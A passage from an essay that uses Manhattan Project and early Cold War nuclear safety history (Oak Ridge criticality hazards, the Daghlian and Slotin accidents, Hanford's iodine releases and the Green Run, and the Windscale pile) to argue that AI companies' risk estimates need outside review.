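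The name "Compton constant" is misleading because Compton left no calculation of a probability, and the quantity would change with the design of the system and the precautions around it. Konopinski and his colleagues could set a limit because they knew the forces involved and which way each assumption erred. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about AI. A company's estimate could be 1 percent or 90 percent depending on choices that no measurement settles, and a company under commercial pressure would have reasons to prefer the lower number.

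The proposal still has merit because critics can look for errors in a written calculation. LA-602 has held up for eighty years partly because it lists its assumptions and identifies what had not been measured. Its weakness as a safety review was that outsiders could not read it until 1979. AI companies would repeat that weakness if they calculated a Compton constant but kept the working secret, and agreement among several companies would be weak evidence if they all started from the same assumptions. It would be more useful to require each company to show its working to someone who does not answer to it and who might notice a mistaken assumption like the one about lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo calculation.

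## Accidental chain reactions at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, 1944–1946

The theorists who judged whether a bomb could ignite the air could argue with one another. Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium, open to anyone on the staff with a scientific degree or similar training, to discuss the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, an official history written in 1946 and 1947, call this a considerable departure from the usual way of protecting military secrets. The usual way was compartmentation, which limited people to the information they needed for their own work, and the Army applied it at the project's other sites. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, compartmentation meant that people were preparing to store and pour a material without knowing that it could start a chain reaction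 on its own.

A criticality accident is an unintended chain reaction in handled or stored material. It gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, though it does not explode like a bomb. Water or a neutron reflector can cause one with less material than the critical mass of bare metal. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Dense or light materials around the uranium or plutonium can reflect escaping neutrons back into it. Water was the danger at Oak Ridge, and accidents with reflectors killed two men at Los Alamos.

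### Segrè and Feynman at Oak Ridge

The best-known account is *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk Richard Feynman gave decades after he led a small group at Los Alamos as a young theorist. In his account, the trouble came to light when Oak Ridge was only beginning to produce tiny amounts of uranium-235, which suggests a date of about 1944. Its staff were also practicing the chemistry of purification, and they kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, although Los Alamos sent them instructions. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and watch them, but the Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place. The senior people at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people under them did not know what they were doing at all.

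Segrè got permission to visit the plant because of the assays, not to look for a safety problem. He saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water, and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way. They said yes. He asked whether it would explode, which had not occurred to them. By Feynman's account, the Army first responded that this showed why nobody should have told Oak Ridge anything, because now its people were upset.

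The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman gives as "20 kilograms or whatever it was", and it knew that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. But that figure applied to a bomb, and in water a far smaller amount is enough. Feynman first said less than a tenth, then corrected himself to a hundredth, which is probably too low. For plutonium, figures in *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) imply that about 600 grams in solution can sustain a reaction, roughly a tenth of the 6.2 kilograms in an early bomb core. Either way, the Army's reassurance was wrong, because the officers did not know that their figure applied only to a bomb, and the people who did know could not see the vats.

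Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, one group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Robert Christy, who led the other group, was supposed to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but had missed the boxes on the other side of the wall, and an ordinary wall does not reliably stop neutrons. Workers could fix these problems simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes a certain distance apart.

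Getting permission to explain the reasons for the rules was harder. A lieutenant passed on the colonel's instruction that Feynman should tell the staff what to do but not how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules unless they understood the reasons for them. He then used a sentence Oppenheimer had given him in case the technically able people were missing from the meeting, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the safety of the plant unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman had no authority to close anything at Oak Ridge, but his refusal would have left the Army responsible for any accident after it had been warned, and that seems to have worked about as well as the authority to stop work.

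The Army could warn Oak Ridge without revealing how to build a bomb. Feynman explained that too much uranium in one place is dangerous, that slow neutrons are more effective than fast ones at causing fission, and that cadmium absorbs neutrons. This was elementary at Los Alamos, but the people at Oak Ridge had never heard any of it. They set up groups to make their own calculations, and their engineers began redesigning the plants.

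A few months later, Feynman returned to review the drawings for a new plant that would process the separated uranium. Its designers had a good rule that no single stuck valve should let uranium build up, for example in an evaporator. Feynman could not read the blueprints, so he pointed to a symbol that might have been a valve or a window and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he had found a flaw. Feynman told this as a story about luck, but it also means that the designers' own check had missed a violation of their main safety rule, and that an outside reviewer found it by accident.

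### How well the story holds up

Feynman was a practiced storyteller, his account has no dates, and we have only his word for the conversations. But the official history, by Hawkins and colleagues, supports the background. It describes the isolation of Los Alamos from the project's other branches as basic policy, and says that Los Alamos obtained the exchanges it needed only "after the most earnest representations". The rules agreed in June 1943 for contact with the Chicago laboratory allowed named people to discuss chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties, but not the design of weapons or the operation of the reactors that made plutonium. A month earlier, a review committee had noted that Los Alamos learned of uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, "somewhat by accident". So it is quite believable that a basic fact about neutrons had not reached Oak Ridge.

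Secrecy was not the only cause. Hugh Paxton, a Los Alamos specialist whose short history of the field appears in Schlesser's training manual *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, explains that engineers had to design the wartime plants without guidance on criticality, because nobody could run the experiments until the plants had produced enough enriched uranium and plutonium. Even a completely open project would have lacked exact limits. But its staff would still have known that water was dangerous, and two groups of theorists were able to calculate useful limits as soon as someone asked them.

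Feynman's further claim that the plant "would have blown up" if nobody had paid attention is too strong. McLaughlin and colleagues, who reviewed criticality accidents in several countries, list none at Oak Ridge before 1954. They attribute the lack of reported accidents in processing plants during the first decade mainly to the small scale of the work and the small amounts of material. They compare the effects of a criticality accident to those of a small chemical explosion on a laboratory bench, which would injure workers without destroying a plant. Their record does support Segrè's observation. Of the 22 accidents they count in processing plants up to 1999, all but one involved solutions or slurries, and none involved material in storage. One of them happened at Oak Ridge in June 1958, in a drum that held about 56 liters of solution.

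The same review supports the argument Feynman made to the colonel. It recommends that operators learn the reasons for their procedures, and it lists poor understanding of the hazard as a contributor to several accidents. Feynman saw a similar effect on productivity at Los Alamos, where young Army technicians ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Feynman had also just replaced an inattentive supervisor, and the group had learned to run several problems at once, so secrecy probably explains only part of the difference. Still, the improvement is hard to reconcile with General Groves's belief that people work better when they know only their own part.

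By early 1946 restrictions between the sites had eased enough for an Oak Ridge team to run its own experiments at Los Alamos. The team wanted to know what would happen if enriched uranium condensed inside the plant's equipment, or if damp air leaked in and reacted with it. They stacked one-inch cubes containing highly enriched uranium and mixed in polyethylene blocks, whose hydrogen slows neutrons as water does. One of their advisers was Louis Slotin, a physicist who had as much practical experience with critical masses as almost anyone and who died within months.

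### Daghlian and Slotin

Los Alamos measured critical masses by bringing a piece of uranium or plutonium close to a chain reaction and recording the neutrons. The physicists called this "tickling the dragon's tail". Paxton writes that they did it by hand because of wartime urgency.

Harry Daghlian, 24, was a graduate student when he joined the group that did this work. On August 21, 1945, he went back late at night to run one more test, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *After WWII, Scientists Conducted Deadly Tests With an Unexploded Nuclear Bomb Core*. The core was the third that Los Alamos had made and would have gone into the next bomb if Japan had not surrendered. He was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around it to measure how much different reflector arrangements lowered the critical mass. According to the accident report, quoted in Wellerstein's *The Third Core's Revenge* (2013),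 Daghlian was holding a brick over the center of the fifth layer when his instruments showed that adding it would make the reaction grow out of control. As he began to pull back, the brick slipped from his hand and fell onto the assembly. He knocked it off with his other hand, felt a tingling and saw a blue glow.

He received an estimated 510 rem, a unit of absorbed radiation adjusted for the biological damage it does. Such a dose is usually fatal, and he died within 25 days, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). The instruments had worked and he had read them correctly, but the setup was flawed because dropping a brick held above the core would complete the dangerous arrangement.

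Slotin helped write the report on Daghlian's accident, dated five days after it. Nine months later, on May 21, 1946, he used the same core to show colleagues a different version of the experiment. This time the reflector was a hollow beryllium hemisphere, which he lowered over the core while holding up one edge with a screwdriver. He had just removed a spacer that would have kept the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, the hemisphere dropped a fraction of an inch, and the people in the room saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin pulled the assembly apart with his hands. He died nine days later, so his dose was probably much higher than Daghlian's. A list of Los Alamos National Laboratory reports includes new dose figures for the accident from December 1967, so the laboratory was still revising its estimates then.

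Fermi had warned Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on as he was. Earlier accidents had also shown the danger. McLaughlin and colleagues list two accidental chain reactions at Los Alamos before Daghlian's, in February and June 1945. In the February one, blocks of uranium hydride and plastic became "swollen and blistered", according to *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, a table of the Atomic Energy Commission's accidents. Slotin knew exactly how Daghlian had died, and the laboratory had a report on it, but the laboratory still allowed people to hold reflectors over plutonium by hand.

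Wartime urgency doesn't explain the accidents very well. Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's, and Slotin's came months into peacetime. There was still a schedule, because the core was due to go to the Bikini tests that summer and was getting what the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, called its "final check". But Wellerstein (2016), in *The blue flash*, gets the impression from the witnesses' accounts that Slotin's session was a poorly planned addition to the day's other work, held because a colleague, Alvin Graves, had asked to see the method. He speculates that having an audience made a mistake more likely. Slotin had also done the procedure several times before, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Death of Louis Slotin*. Those successes probably made the method look safer, although they showed only that his hand had not slipped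 yet.

People at Oak Ridge were at risk because nobody had told them about the hazard, and a few hours of explanation removed most of the danger. The experimenters at Los Alamos already knew more about the hazard than anyone, and their in-house review had just examined a death from it, so more information would not have saved Slotin. He needed somebody with the authority to forbid his method and the willingness to do so even though he was a respected expert and one of the reviewers.

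Paxton later argued that safety depends on the supervisor closest to the work and that attempts to control details from a distance are "misguided", because they encourage people to think that somebody else is looking after them. Oak Ridge supports his view, since rules without reasons would probably have failed there, but Slotin's death is evidence against it, because the person closest to the work was the one taking the risk. Schlesser's manual also quotes a safety official who described a series of explosions that had killed six people at his laboratory. When his staff reminded him that he had twice asked for written procedures, he answered that he could have asked forty times and still have failed in his duty, because he had not used every means he had to prevent the accidents. By that standard, Fermi's warning was accurate but far from sufficient.

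Compartmentation had not disappeared from Los Alamos either. A security guard, Patrick Cleary, was in the room with Slotin because the plutonium was too valuable to leave unguarded. He said afterward that he had not known what the sphere was, "or anything about it". Like the workers at Oak Ridge, he was uninformed, although the laboratory was full of people who could have told him. He fled when he heard the shouting, and the scientists called him back so that they could work out where everyone had been standing. He was the last to leave because he had to wait for another guard to relieve him. *The Slotin Accident*, an account from the Los Alamos archives, reports that he also received a heavy dose.

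Los Alamos issued a press release about Slotin's accident almost immediately, and national newspapers had the story by May 25, while he was still alive. The medical details were not published until 1952, when a journal article described him and Daghlian without naming them. The problem at Oak Ridge took much longer to become public, perhaps because the staff had corrected it before it hurt anyone. Most people who know about it learned of it from Feynman.

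### Putting distance between people and plutonium

After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand. Its operators moved to a control point a quarter of a mile away, and Oak Ridge and later Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, put their experiments in shielded cells. In 1947 Los Alamos ran remote-controlled experiments on how closely people can store pieces of bomb material, a question Feynman's group had answered on paper. Staff arranged the country's entire stockpile of bomb cores, as many as 27 at a time, in rows and layers inside concrete enclosures that closed by remote control, while an Army tank helped guard them. The general rule they drew from the results later proved faulty, but it erred on the safe side.

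Operators kept making mistakes. McLaughlin and colleagues list eight more accidental chain reactions in Los Alamos experiments between 1949 and 1962. Paxton recalled that the person at the controls during one of the early ones exclaimed "a disaster!", but that with the operators a quarter of a mile from the material, none of these bursts did any harm. He contrasted them with what he called a serious accident in December 1958 at a Los Alamos processing plant, where workers relied on safe practices rather than shielding or distance.

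## Radioactive releases from the Hanford plutonium plant

After Slotin's death, distance and shielding protected the people who experimented with plutonium, but not those who lived near the plant that made it. Hanford, on the Columbia River in southeastern Washington State, released about 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, according to *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, a summary of a later reconstruction by the federal health agency ATSDR. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania released 15 curies, according to *CD Summary*, a bulletin of Oregon's health department. Hanford's safety staff measured the contamination almost from the beginning and helped cut it to a thousandth of its wartime peak by 1949, but people living nearby learned about it only in 1986.

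Much of the evidence comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994 and which reported in 1995. Its inquiries helped get records declassified, and it heard from people who had lived downwind.

### Why dissolving the fuel released iodine

Neutrons in Hanford's reactors turned some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium, while fission left iodine-131 and other fragments in the fuel. To extract the plutonium, workers dissolved the fuel in acid. Most of the fragments stayed in the liquid, but the iodine bubbled out as a gas, went up tall stacks and settled on the surrounding farmland. Cows ate it with the grass, and it passed into their milk.

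The simplest remedy was to wait before dissolving the fuel. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so about 65 percent of it remains after five days, 25 percent after 16 days, 0.04 percent after 90 days and less than a millionth after six months.

Letting fuel cool longer before dissolving it delays the first plutonium but need not reduce later output, since the plant can still dissolve fuel as fast as the reactors discharge it. Because the government cared most about the first delivery in early 1945, Hanford dissolved fuel after only a few days of cooling. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, from a 1994 review of the dose reconstruction, gives this short cooling time as the main reason most of the iodine escaped in 1944–1947. ACHRE puts the releases in those years at nearly 685,000 curies.

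During the Cold War, the plant routinely cooled its fuel for longer than it had in wartime. Cooling times of 90 to 100 days were common by 1949 and later reached about six months. In 1948 the plant also began using scrubbers, which removed an estimated 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust. The most notorious release came from a decision to skip both precautions for one batch of fuel.

### What the safety staff knew and what residents heard

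Hanford's Health Instrument Divisions, under the physicist Herbert Parker, were responsible for radiation safety. Their reviewers worked for the contractor that ran the plant, first DuPont and then General Electric. They sampled air, soil, water and plants over a wide area and soon identified iodine as the most immediate danger. Over the years, Hanford's health physicists adopted three precautions, choosing weather that would carry the gas away from the ground near the plant, letting the fuel cool for longer, and cleaning the exhaust.

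Managers accepted all three, though the last two became routine mainly after the war ended and the strongest reason for refusing them was gone. In 1947 the new AEC reviewed its plants, which had largely run themselves until then, and its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". A working group on stack gases followed in 1948. Its chairman wrote that, because the risk estimates were so uncertain, "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present". In-house review worked fairly well here, since the staff had the measurements and the AEC's advisers backed them from above.

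Hanford did not share its radiation measurements with its neighbors. During the war, DuPont proposed a practice evacuation of the Hanford camp, but General Groves refused because it would ruin the project's security. In 1946, to find out how much iodine farm animals were taking up, two security agents took a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, around nearby farms as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture". They told farmers that he was testing an instrument for judging the health and vigor of livestock. Herde described years later how he held the probe over the animals' thyroids while the owners were looking elsewhere. The trip gave Hanford useful data, but the farmers could do nothing with it.

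In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia might have to be closed to public fishing. He and others worried about the effect on public relations, and officials also feared that figures on the river's contamination would let someone work out how much plutonium Hanford made. Hanford published no such figures and gave no warning about the fish until many years later. H.R. Chin, a chemist for the Pasco water district, said that confidential memos told him not to drink from the river or irrigate crops with it, and that he would have lost his job if he had told anyone. He told this to Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter for Spokane's *Spokesman-Review*, who recounted it in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Karen Dorn Steele's Interview* (2019). This is one man's recollection, reported secondhand, but it fits what Parker was telling his superiors.

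### The Green Run

The fear that Hanford's emissions would reveal its output was reasonable, because the United States was about to try the same method on the Soviet Union. In September 1949, American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Jack Healy of the Health Instrument Divisions also found some on an air filter he had put on a mountain near Hanford for another purpose. The Air Force now wanted to find the Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their production from the gases they released.

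The Air Force had already tested its instruments on American plants, in twenty flights at Oak Ridge and three at Hanford. The instruments detected releases up to fifteen miles from Oak Ridge but no more than two miles from Hanford, because Hanford's releases had become too small. On October 25, 1949, representatives of the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric met at Hanford and agreed to create a stronger source by dissolving "green" fuel, which had cooled only briefly. Carl Gamertsfelder, one of the scientists involved, later told reporters that they had assumed the Soviets, in their hurry to catch up, would also be dissolving green fuel.

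The plan required a layer of warm air to hold the gas at low altitude, dry and clear skies, a wind of less than fifteen miles an hour from the west or southwest, and strong dilution of the plume before it touched the ground. These conditions suited the aircraft, but they resembled the rules that normally protected people living nearby. On the evening of December 2 the weather was not what the planners had expected, but Healy decided to go ahead. Some have suggested that the Air Force pressed him to, but he remembered no pressure.

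In the early hours of December 3 the plant dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers off. ACHRE estimates that this released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. Nuclear Monitor (1992), an activist newsletter, gives 11,000. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) gives almost 28,000 curies for the whole release, most of which was presumably xenon-133, a gas that does not settle on grass or collect in the body. Normally, the fuel would have cooled for 90 days, leaving nearly 600 times less iodine through decay, and the scrubbers would have removed nine-tenths of what remained. The same batch would then have released little more than one curie of iodine.

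The plume sat over the area for several days until a storm pushed it north-northeast. Contamination on plants reached 400 times the level that the staff then considered safe for livestock to eat permanently, and animal thyroids reached about 80 times their limit. Fallout near the stack also contaminated the monitoring instruments, which made it hard to tell radioactivity in the environment from radioactivity on the instruments themselves. The aircraft still followed the gas for more than 100 miles. A 1950 report that Healy co-wrote blamed "the worst possible meteorological conditions for such a test" and estimated that good weather could have extended that distance up to tenfold.

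Healy could have postponed the release, so Hanford's in-house reviewers had a power to stop work that Oak Ridge's visitors and Fermi lacked. But his group was also running much of the experiment, and nobody outside it could insist on waiting for the agreed weather. Parker objected afterward. In his report for December, he called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that the radioactivity had come close enough to significant levels that his divisions would resist a repetition.

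Even Parker's objection missed the main danger, because nobody at Hanford yet understood that people take in most of their radioactive iodine through milk. Healy later said that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known. Like the designers of Castle Bravo, the planners lacked knowledge they needed, but they were luckier. ACHRE estimates that the Green Run would be expected to cause 0.04 fatal cancers among 30,000 people, so it most likely caused none. Many cows would have been eating stored feed in December, although Steele found that some were on grass near Walla Walla, where rain brought the iodine down.

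It is unclear what the country gained from the Green Run. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work never mention it. A 1952 AEC report on methods for detecting plutonium plants mentions it only in a list of past uses of a particular instrument, and relies instead on Hanford's routine surveys. If those surveys were good enough, the experiment was probably unnecessary.

### How the records came out

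Steele began covering Hanford in the early 1980s, when the government was considering it as a national dump for nuclear waste. In 1984 an engineer at PUREX, a Hanford plant that separated plutonium, told her that the plant had listed 40 kilograms of plutonium as missing. It might have collected in the bend of a pipe, where it could start a chain reaction, the same hazard Segrè had looked for at Oak Ridge. The engineer told her to ask for reports on "Materials Unaccounted For", and she obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. An FBI agent visited the newsroom to ask why she wanted to know. Hanford officials later said that nobody had stolen the plutonium but did not say where it was.

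Steele then met Tom Bailie, a farmer across the river from the plant, who said the only thing Hanford had ever done to his neighbors was kill a few sheep. Her editors distrusted the story until she found documents showing that accidents had affected the area. Bailie introduced her to a couple who kept a map of neighbors who had died of cancer or heart attacks, and to families who had lost lambs in the early 1960s. The map is weak evidence, since both diseases are common and the couple knew what they were looking for. But her July 1985 article brought the farmers' accounts to the public and made the government's refusal to release records harder to defend.

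Steele's newspaper, the Hanford Education Action League (HEAL) and the Environmental Policy Institute in Washington, D.C., requested the early records. By Steele's account, the newspaper had to go to court, where the government argued that the documents might reveal the secret of the bomb. The requesters answered that they wanted environmental monitoring reports. In February 1986 the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages, according to ACHRE; Steele remembers 15,000. Hanford's manager, Michael Lawrence, told the press that operations had been very safe since 1970. When reporters asked about earlier decades, he said he would let the public decide.

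Thirty-six years after the release, as Steele and Tim Connor of HEAL read through the pile, Connor found a monitoring report from December 1949 with a drawing of the plume. The purpose of the release emerged later. According to Nuclear Monitor, the Department of Energy disclosed most of the 1950 report in May 1989, after another request from HEAL. Later documents confirmed that aircraft had followed the plume. Senator John Glenn then asked GAO whether there had been other secret releases. GAO reported twelve in 1993, and further searches by the departments of Defense and Energy raised the number to several hundred between 1944 and the 1960s, most of them small. The departments had never counted them, and may not have known how many there were.

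### The dose reconstruction and the thyroid study

The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction tried to estimate how much radiation residents had received. One of its reports, *Iodine-131 releases from the Hanford Site, 1944–1947*, describes the first step. Analysts reconstructed the daily operations of the two separation plants, traced the iodine in each load of fuel from the reactor to the dissolving tank, and used statistical models to estimate the releases hour by hour. They then had to estimate where the wind took the iodine, what the cows ate and how much milk people drank.

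The largest releases were in 1945. Children up to the age of five in Adams, Benton and Franklin counties received the highest doses, because they drank a lot of milk and their small thyroids concentrated the iodine in it. ACHRE calculates that the releases of 1945–1947 would cause 1.6 extra cases of thyroid cancer among about 3,200 exposed people. The routine wartime work was far more dangerous than the Green Run, which released only about 1 percent as much iodine but became much better known because it was deliberate.

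Congress ordered the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study in 1988, and CDC, the federal public health agency, paid for it. CDC's *HTDS Guide* explains that researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle sampled 5,199 birth records from the years when the youngest children would have received the largest doses. They found 3,440 people who were willing to take part and could provide enough information. Each had a thyroid examination, including an ultrasound scan, and answered questions about where they had lived and what milk they had drunk. *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report* (Davis, Kopecky and colleagues, 2002) describes precautions against bias, such as hiding participants' doses from the people who reviewed their medical records. Estimated thyroid doses averaged about 17 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). By comparison, volunteers in a 1960s experiment in Idaho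 who drank milk from deliberately contaminated pasture received at most 0.63 rad.

The rates of thyroid cancer, underactive thyroid and other conditions were about the same whatever the dose, and they resembled rates elsewhere. If the iodine had caused disease, people with larger doses should have had more of it. CDC said that any extra risk was probably too small to observe with the best methods available, but that the results did not prove the radiation harmless.

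Critics thought the researchers had oversold the result. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* reports complaints that they had exaggerated the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. The same critics objected that the study had ignored both fallout from the Nevada bomb tests and uncertainty in the doses. The final report estimated the Nevada doses and examined whether they changed the outcome. Steele recalls that a National Academy of Sciences panel pressed the researchers hard on their statistics, and thinks the researchers should have said they could not answer the question. She also notes that studies of Chernobyl, the Marshall Islands and the Nevada tests did find a link.

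The critics have a strong case on cancer. If 20 of the participants would have developed thyroid cancer anyway, chance alone could easily change the number by four or five, so one or two extra cases would be impossible to distinguish from chance. The study had a better chance of detecting an effect on more common conditions, and finding none is evidence against a large effect. Steele's other explanation, that the reconstruction underestimated the doses, is weaker. If every dose were too low by the same proportion, people with larger doses would still have more disease, and the iodine would only look more dangerous per rad than it was. Random errors in the doses, however, would obscure a real pattern by mixing highly exposed people with lightly exposed ones. Such errors were likely, since the doses depended on what families remembered about the milk a child drank half a century earlier.

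The secrecy damaged the evidence as well as the neighbors' trust. In 1946 Herde could measure iodine in a cow's thyroid with a hand-held probe. Hanford could have measured children the same way, and a study begun then would have needed far less guesswork than one done in the 1990s, when the iodine had been gone for decades.

### Secrecy for reasons other than security

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found that officials had often kept secrets to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan Project in 1947, it decided to keep the project's medical experiments secret because of "adverse effects on public opinion" and possible "legal suits", even where nobody had cited national security. This finding is about research on people, including patients injected with plutonium, and does not by itself explain the silence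 about Hanford's stacks. ACHRE says more generally that the government concealed information about environmental releases partly for national security and partly for other reasons.

Papers that ACHRE collected from other sites show concern about injury claims and bad publicity. A 1946 memo from Los Alamos records that Oppenheimer wanted reports on health problems classified separately, and its writer believed the purpose was to protect the project against people "claiming to have been damaged". In 1949 the Army was preparing to scatter radioactive metal at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, to test weapons that would contaminate land. Its safety panel of cleared outside advisers worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters might discover the site. The panel's chairman, Joseph Hamilton, who was enthusiastic about the weapons, described the health risk as slight and the publicity as "most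 deleterious to the program". He proposed announcing the tests, perhaps because an announcement would attract less attention than a discovery, but officials turned him down. A memo prepared for President Truman warned that people's poor understanding of radiation could cause a bad public reaction.

Secrecy was easier to justify for the Green Run. ACHRE found it difficult to argue with hiding the release's purpose, since the Soviet Union could have changed its plants to defeat the detection method being tested. But ACHRE distinguishes among the purpose of a risky activity, its technical means, and the fact that it puts people at risk. The government announced many bomb tests without publishing the bomb's design. It might have warned people near Hanford of a release without mentioning the Air Force, although a warning just before an unusual release would have given Soviet intelligence some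 information. A warning in 1949 would also have been incomplete, because officials did not yet know to tell parents to avoid fresh milk.

AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes ACHRE's conclusion that the physical harm from the radiation was probably smaller than the harm from secrecy and later dishonesty. That judgment is more secure for the deliberate releases than for the much larger wartime ones, whose effects remain in dispute. ACHRE also concluded, with qualifications, that another Green Run could happen, even though the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was by then overseeing Hanford's defense plants. Environmental law applied to secret programs, but officials could still invoke national security to avoid public review. ACHRE wanted another form of scrutiny in those cases, and records good enough to show people later what had happened to them.

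### The residents' lawsuits

In 1990 Energy Secretary James Watkins acknowledged that the early releases had been large enough to endanger health. Residents soon began suing the companies that had run Hanford, and the federal court in eastern Washington combined their cases. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer whom both sides had accepted as an expert, reported that the dose reconstruction underestimated what residents had received. In 1995 the judge, Alan McDonald, sealed Pigford's report. A lawyer read it to Steele over the telephone, but neither her newspaper nor the plaintiffs could get it unsealed. In 1998 McDonald threw out a large share of the claims, and an appeals court restored many of them. He stepped down from the case in 2003, after a plaintiffs' lawyer found that he had been buying farmland near Hanford and certifying it free of contamination to get a federal loan. McDonald denied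 wrongdoing.

The remaining plaintiffs had to show that Hanford had "more likely than not" caused their own illness, which is hard to do for a disease that also occurs naturally. If radiation raises the number of thyroid cancers in a town from 10 to 15, it caused a third of the cases, but nobody can tell which ones. Each patient has only a one-in-three chance of having become ill because of the radiation, so all 15 would lose on the statistics alone. To win on that basis, a person has to show that radiation more than doubled their risk.

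In 2005 a jury heard six test cases. It awarded two people with thyroid cancer a little over $500,000 between them, rejected three claims and could not agree about Shannon Rhodes, who also had thyroid cancer. A second jury ruled against her later that year. Deborah Clark, who was born in the month of the Green Run and had lost her voice box to thyroid cancer, asked in 2010 for an early trial. Her lawyer sought $20 million, and the companies' lawyer suggested her case was worth about $10,000. The judge refused to hear her case ahead of the others, and she died the next year. The parties settled the last cases in 2015. The government, which had agreed to indemnify its contractors, reportedly paid about $7 million in damages and more than $60 million in legal fees.

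## The Windscale fire and the Mayak explosion of 1957

In the autumn of 1957, two plutonium plants had serious accidents less than two weeks apart. On September 29 a waste tank exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plant in the southern Urals. On October 10 operators found a reactor on fire at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England. British newspapers reported the fire within days, and the government gave Parliament a written account of its cause within a month but kept the full inquiry report secret for thirty years. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989 (Davies, 2017, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*).

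### The Windscale piles

The American law that created Restricted Data in 1946 also stopped the United States from sharing it with allies, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain therefore built its own plutonium plant at Windscale. Its two reactors, known as piles, started up in October 1950 and June 1951. Each was a block of graphite, which slows neutrons down, with horizontal channels for uranium rods in finned aluminum cans. The American reactors at Hanford were cooled with water, but the British designers feared that a reactor that lost its water could run out of control within seconds. They also had trouble finding a remote site with enough pure water, so they used air, which fans blew through the channels and up a chimney 120 meters tall. Air cooling removed the danger of losing water, but it would supply oxygen to any fire and carry the smoke up the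 chimney into the open air.

While the chimneys were under construction, the physicist Terence Price asked at a meeting what would happen if a can of fuel split open and the uranium caught fire. The others there thought the problem too difficult to deal with, and his question did not appear in the minutes. John Cockcroft, who directed the atomic research establishment at Harwell, was worried enough to order filters. By then they could be fitted only at the top of the chimneys, which was expensive and delayed the work, and people called them "Cockcroft's Folly". During the fire they caught about 95 percent of the radioactive dust, though they were much less effective against iodine gas. The plant got its filters because Cockcroft, who was far senior to Price, took up the question.

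Other warnings had no effect. Fuel cans pushed out of the back of a pile often missed the water channel meant to catch them, and staff walked through the air ducts to scoop them up with shovels. When the scientist Frank Leslie found radioactivity around the site and in the nearby village, managers kept his finding secret, even from the plant's own staff.

The graphite was also a hazard because neutrons knocked carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal, and the displaced atoms stored energy, called Wigner energy. If the graphite gets hot enough, the atoms slip back and release this energy as heat, which can trigger further releases in the surrounding graphite. To prevent a sudden release, the operators periodically released the energy on purpose. They ran the pile without its normal cooling until the graphite passed about 250°C, then let the heat spread through the block. They had done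 this eight times in Pile 1, and it was becoming harder to get all the energy out. American scientists had warned that a release could start a fire, but Britain had little experience with irradiated graphite.

Britain was hurrying to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing, and the bomb program needed tritium. The plant loaded Pile 1 with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, both of which burn easily, to produce tritium when neutrons hit the lithium. It also cut down the cooling fins on the fuel cans so that the fuel would run hotter. Technical staff objected to each change, but their superiors overrode them. The changes moved the hottest parts of the pile away from its temperature sensors (thermocouples), which the designers had placed to suit the original pattern of heat.

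### October 7 to 12

On October 7 the operators began the ninth Wigner release. Temperatures soon started falling in all but one channel, which suggested that most of the graphite had not released its energy. On the morning of October 8 they heated the pile again. Temperatures rose throughout the core, which the operators took as a success. They had no instruments in the hottest parts of the core, so they could not see that some of the fuel was overheating.

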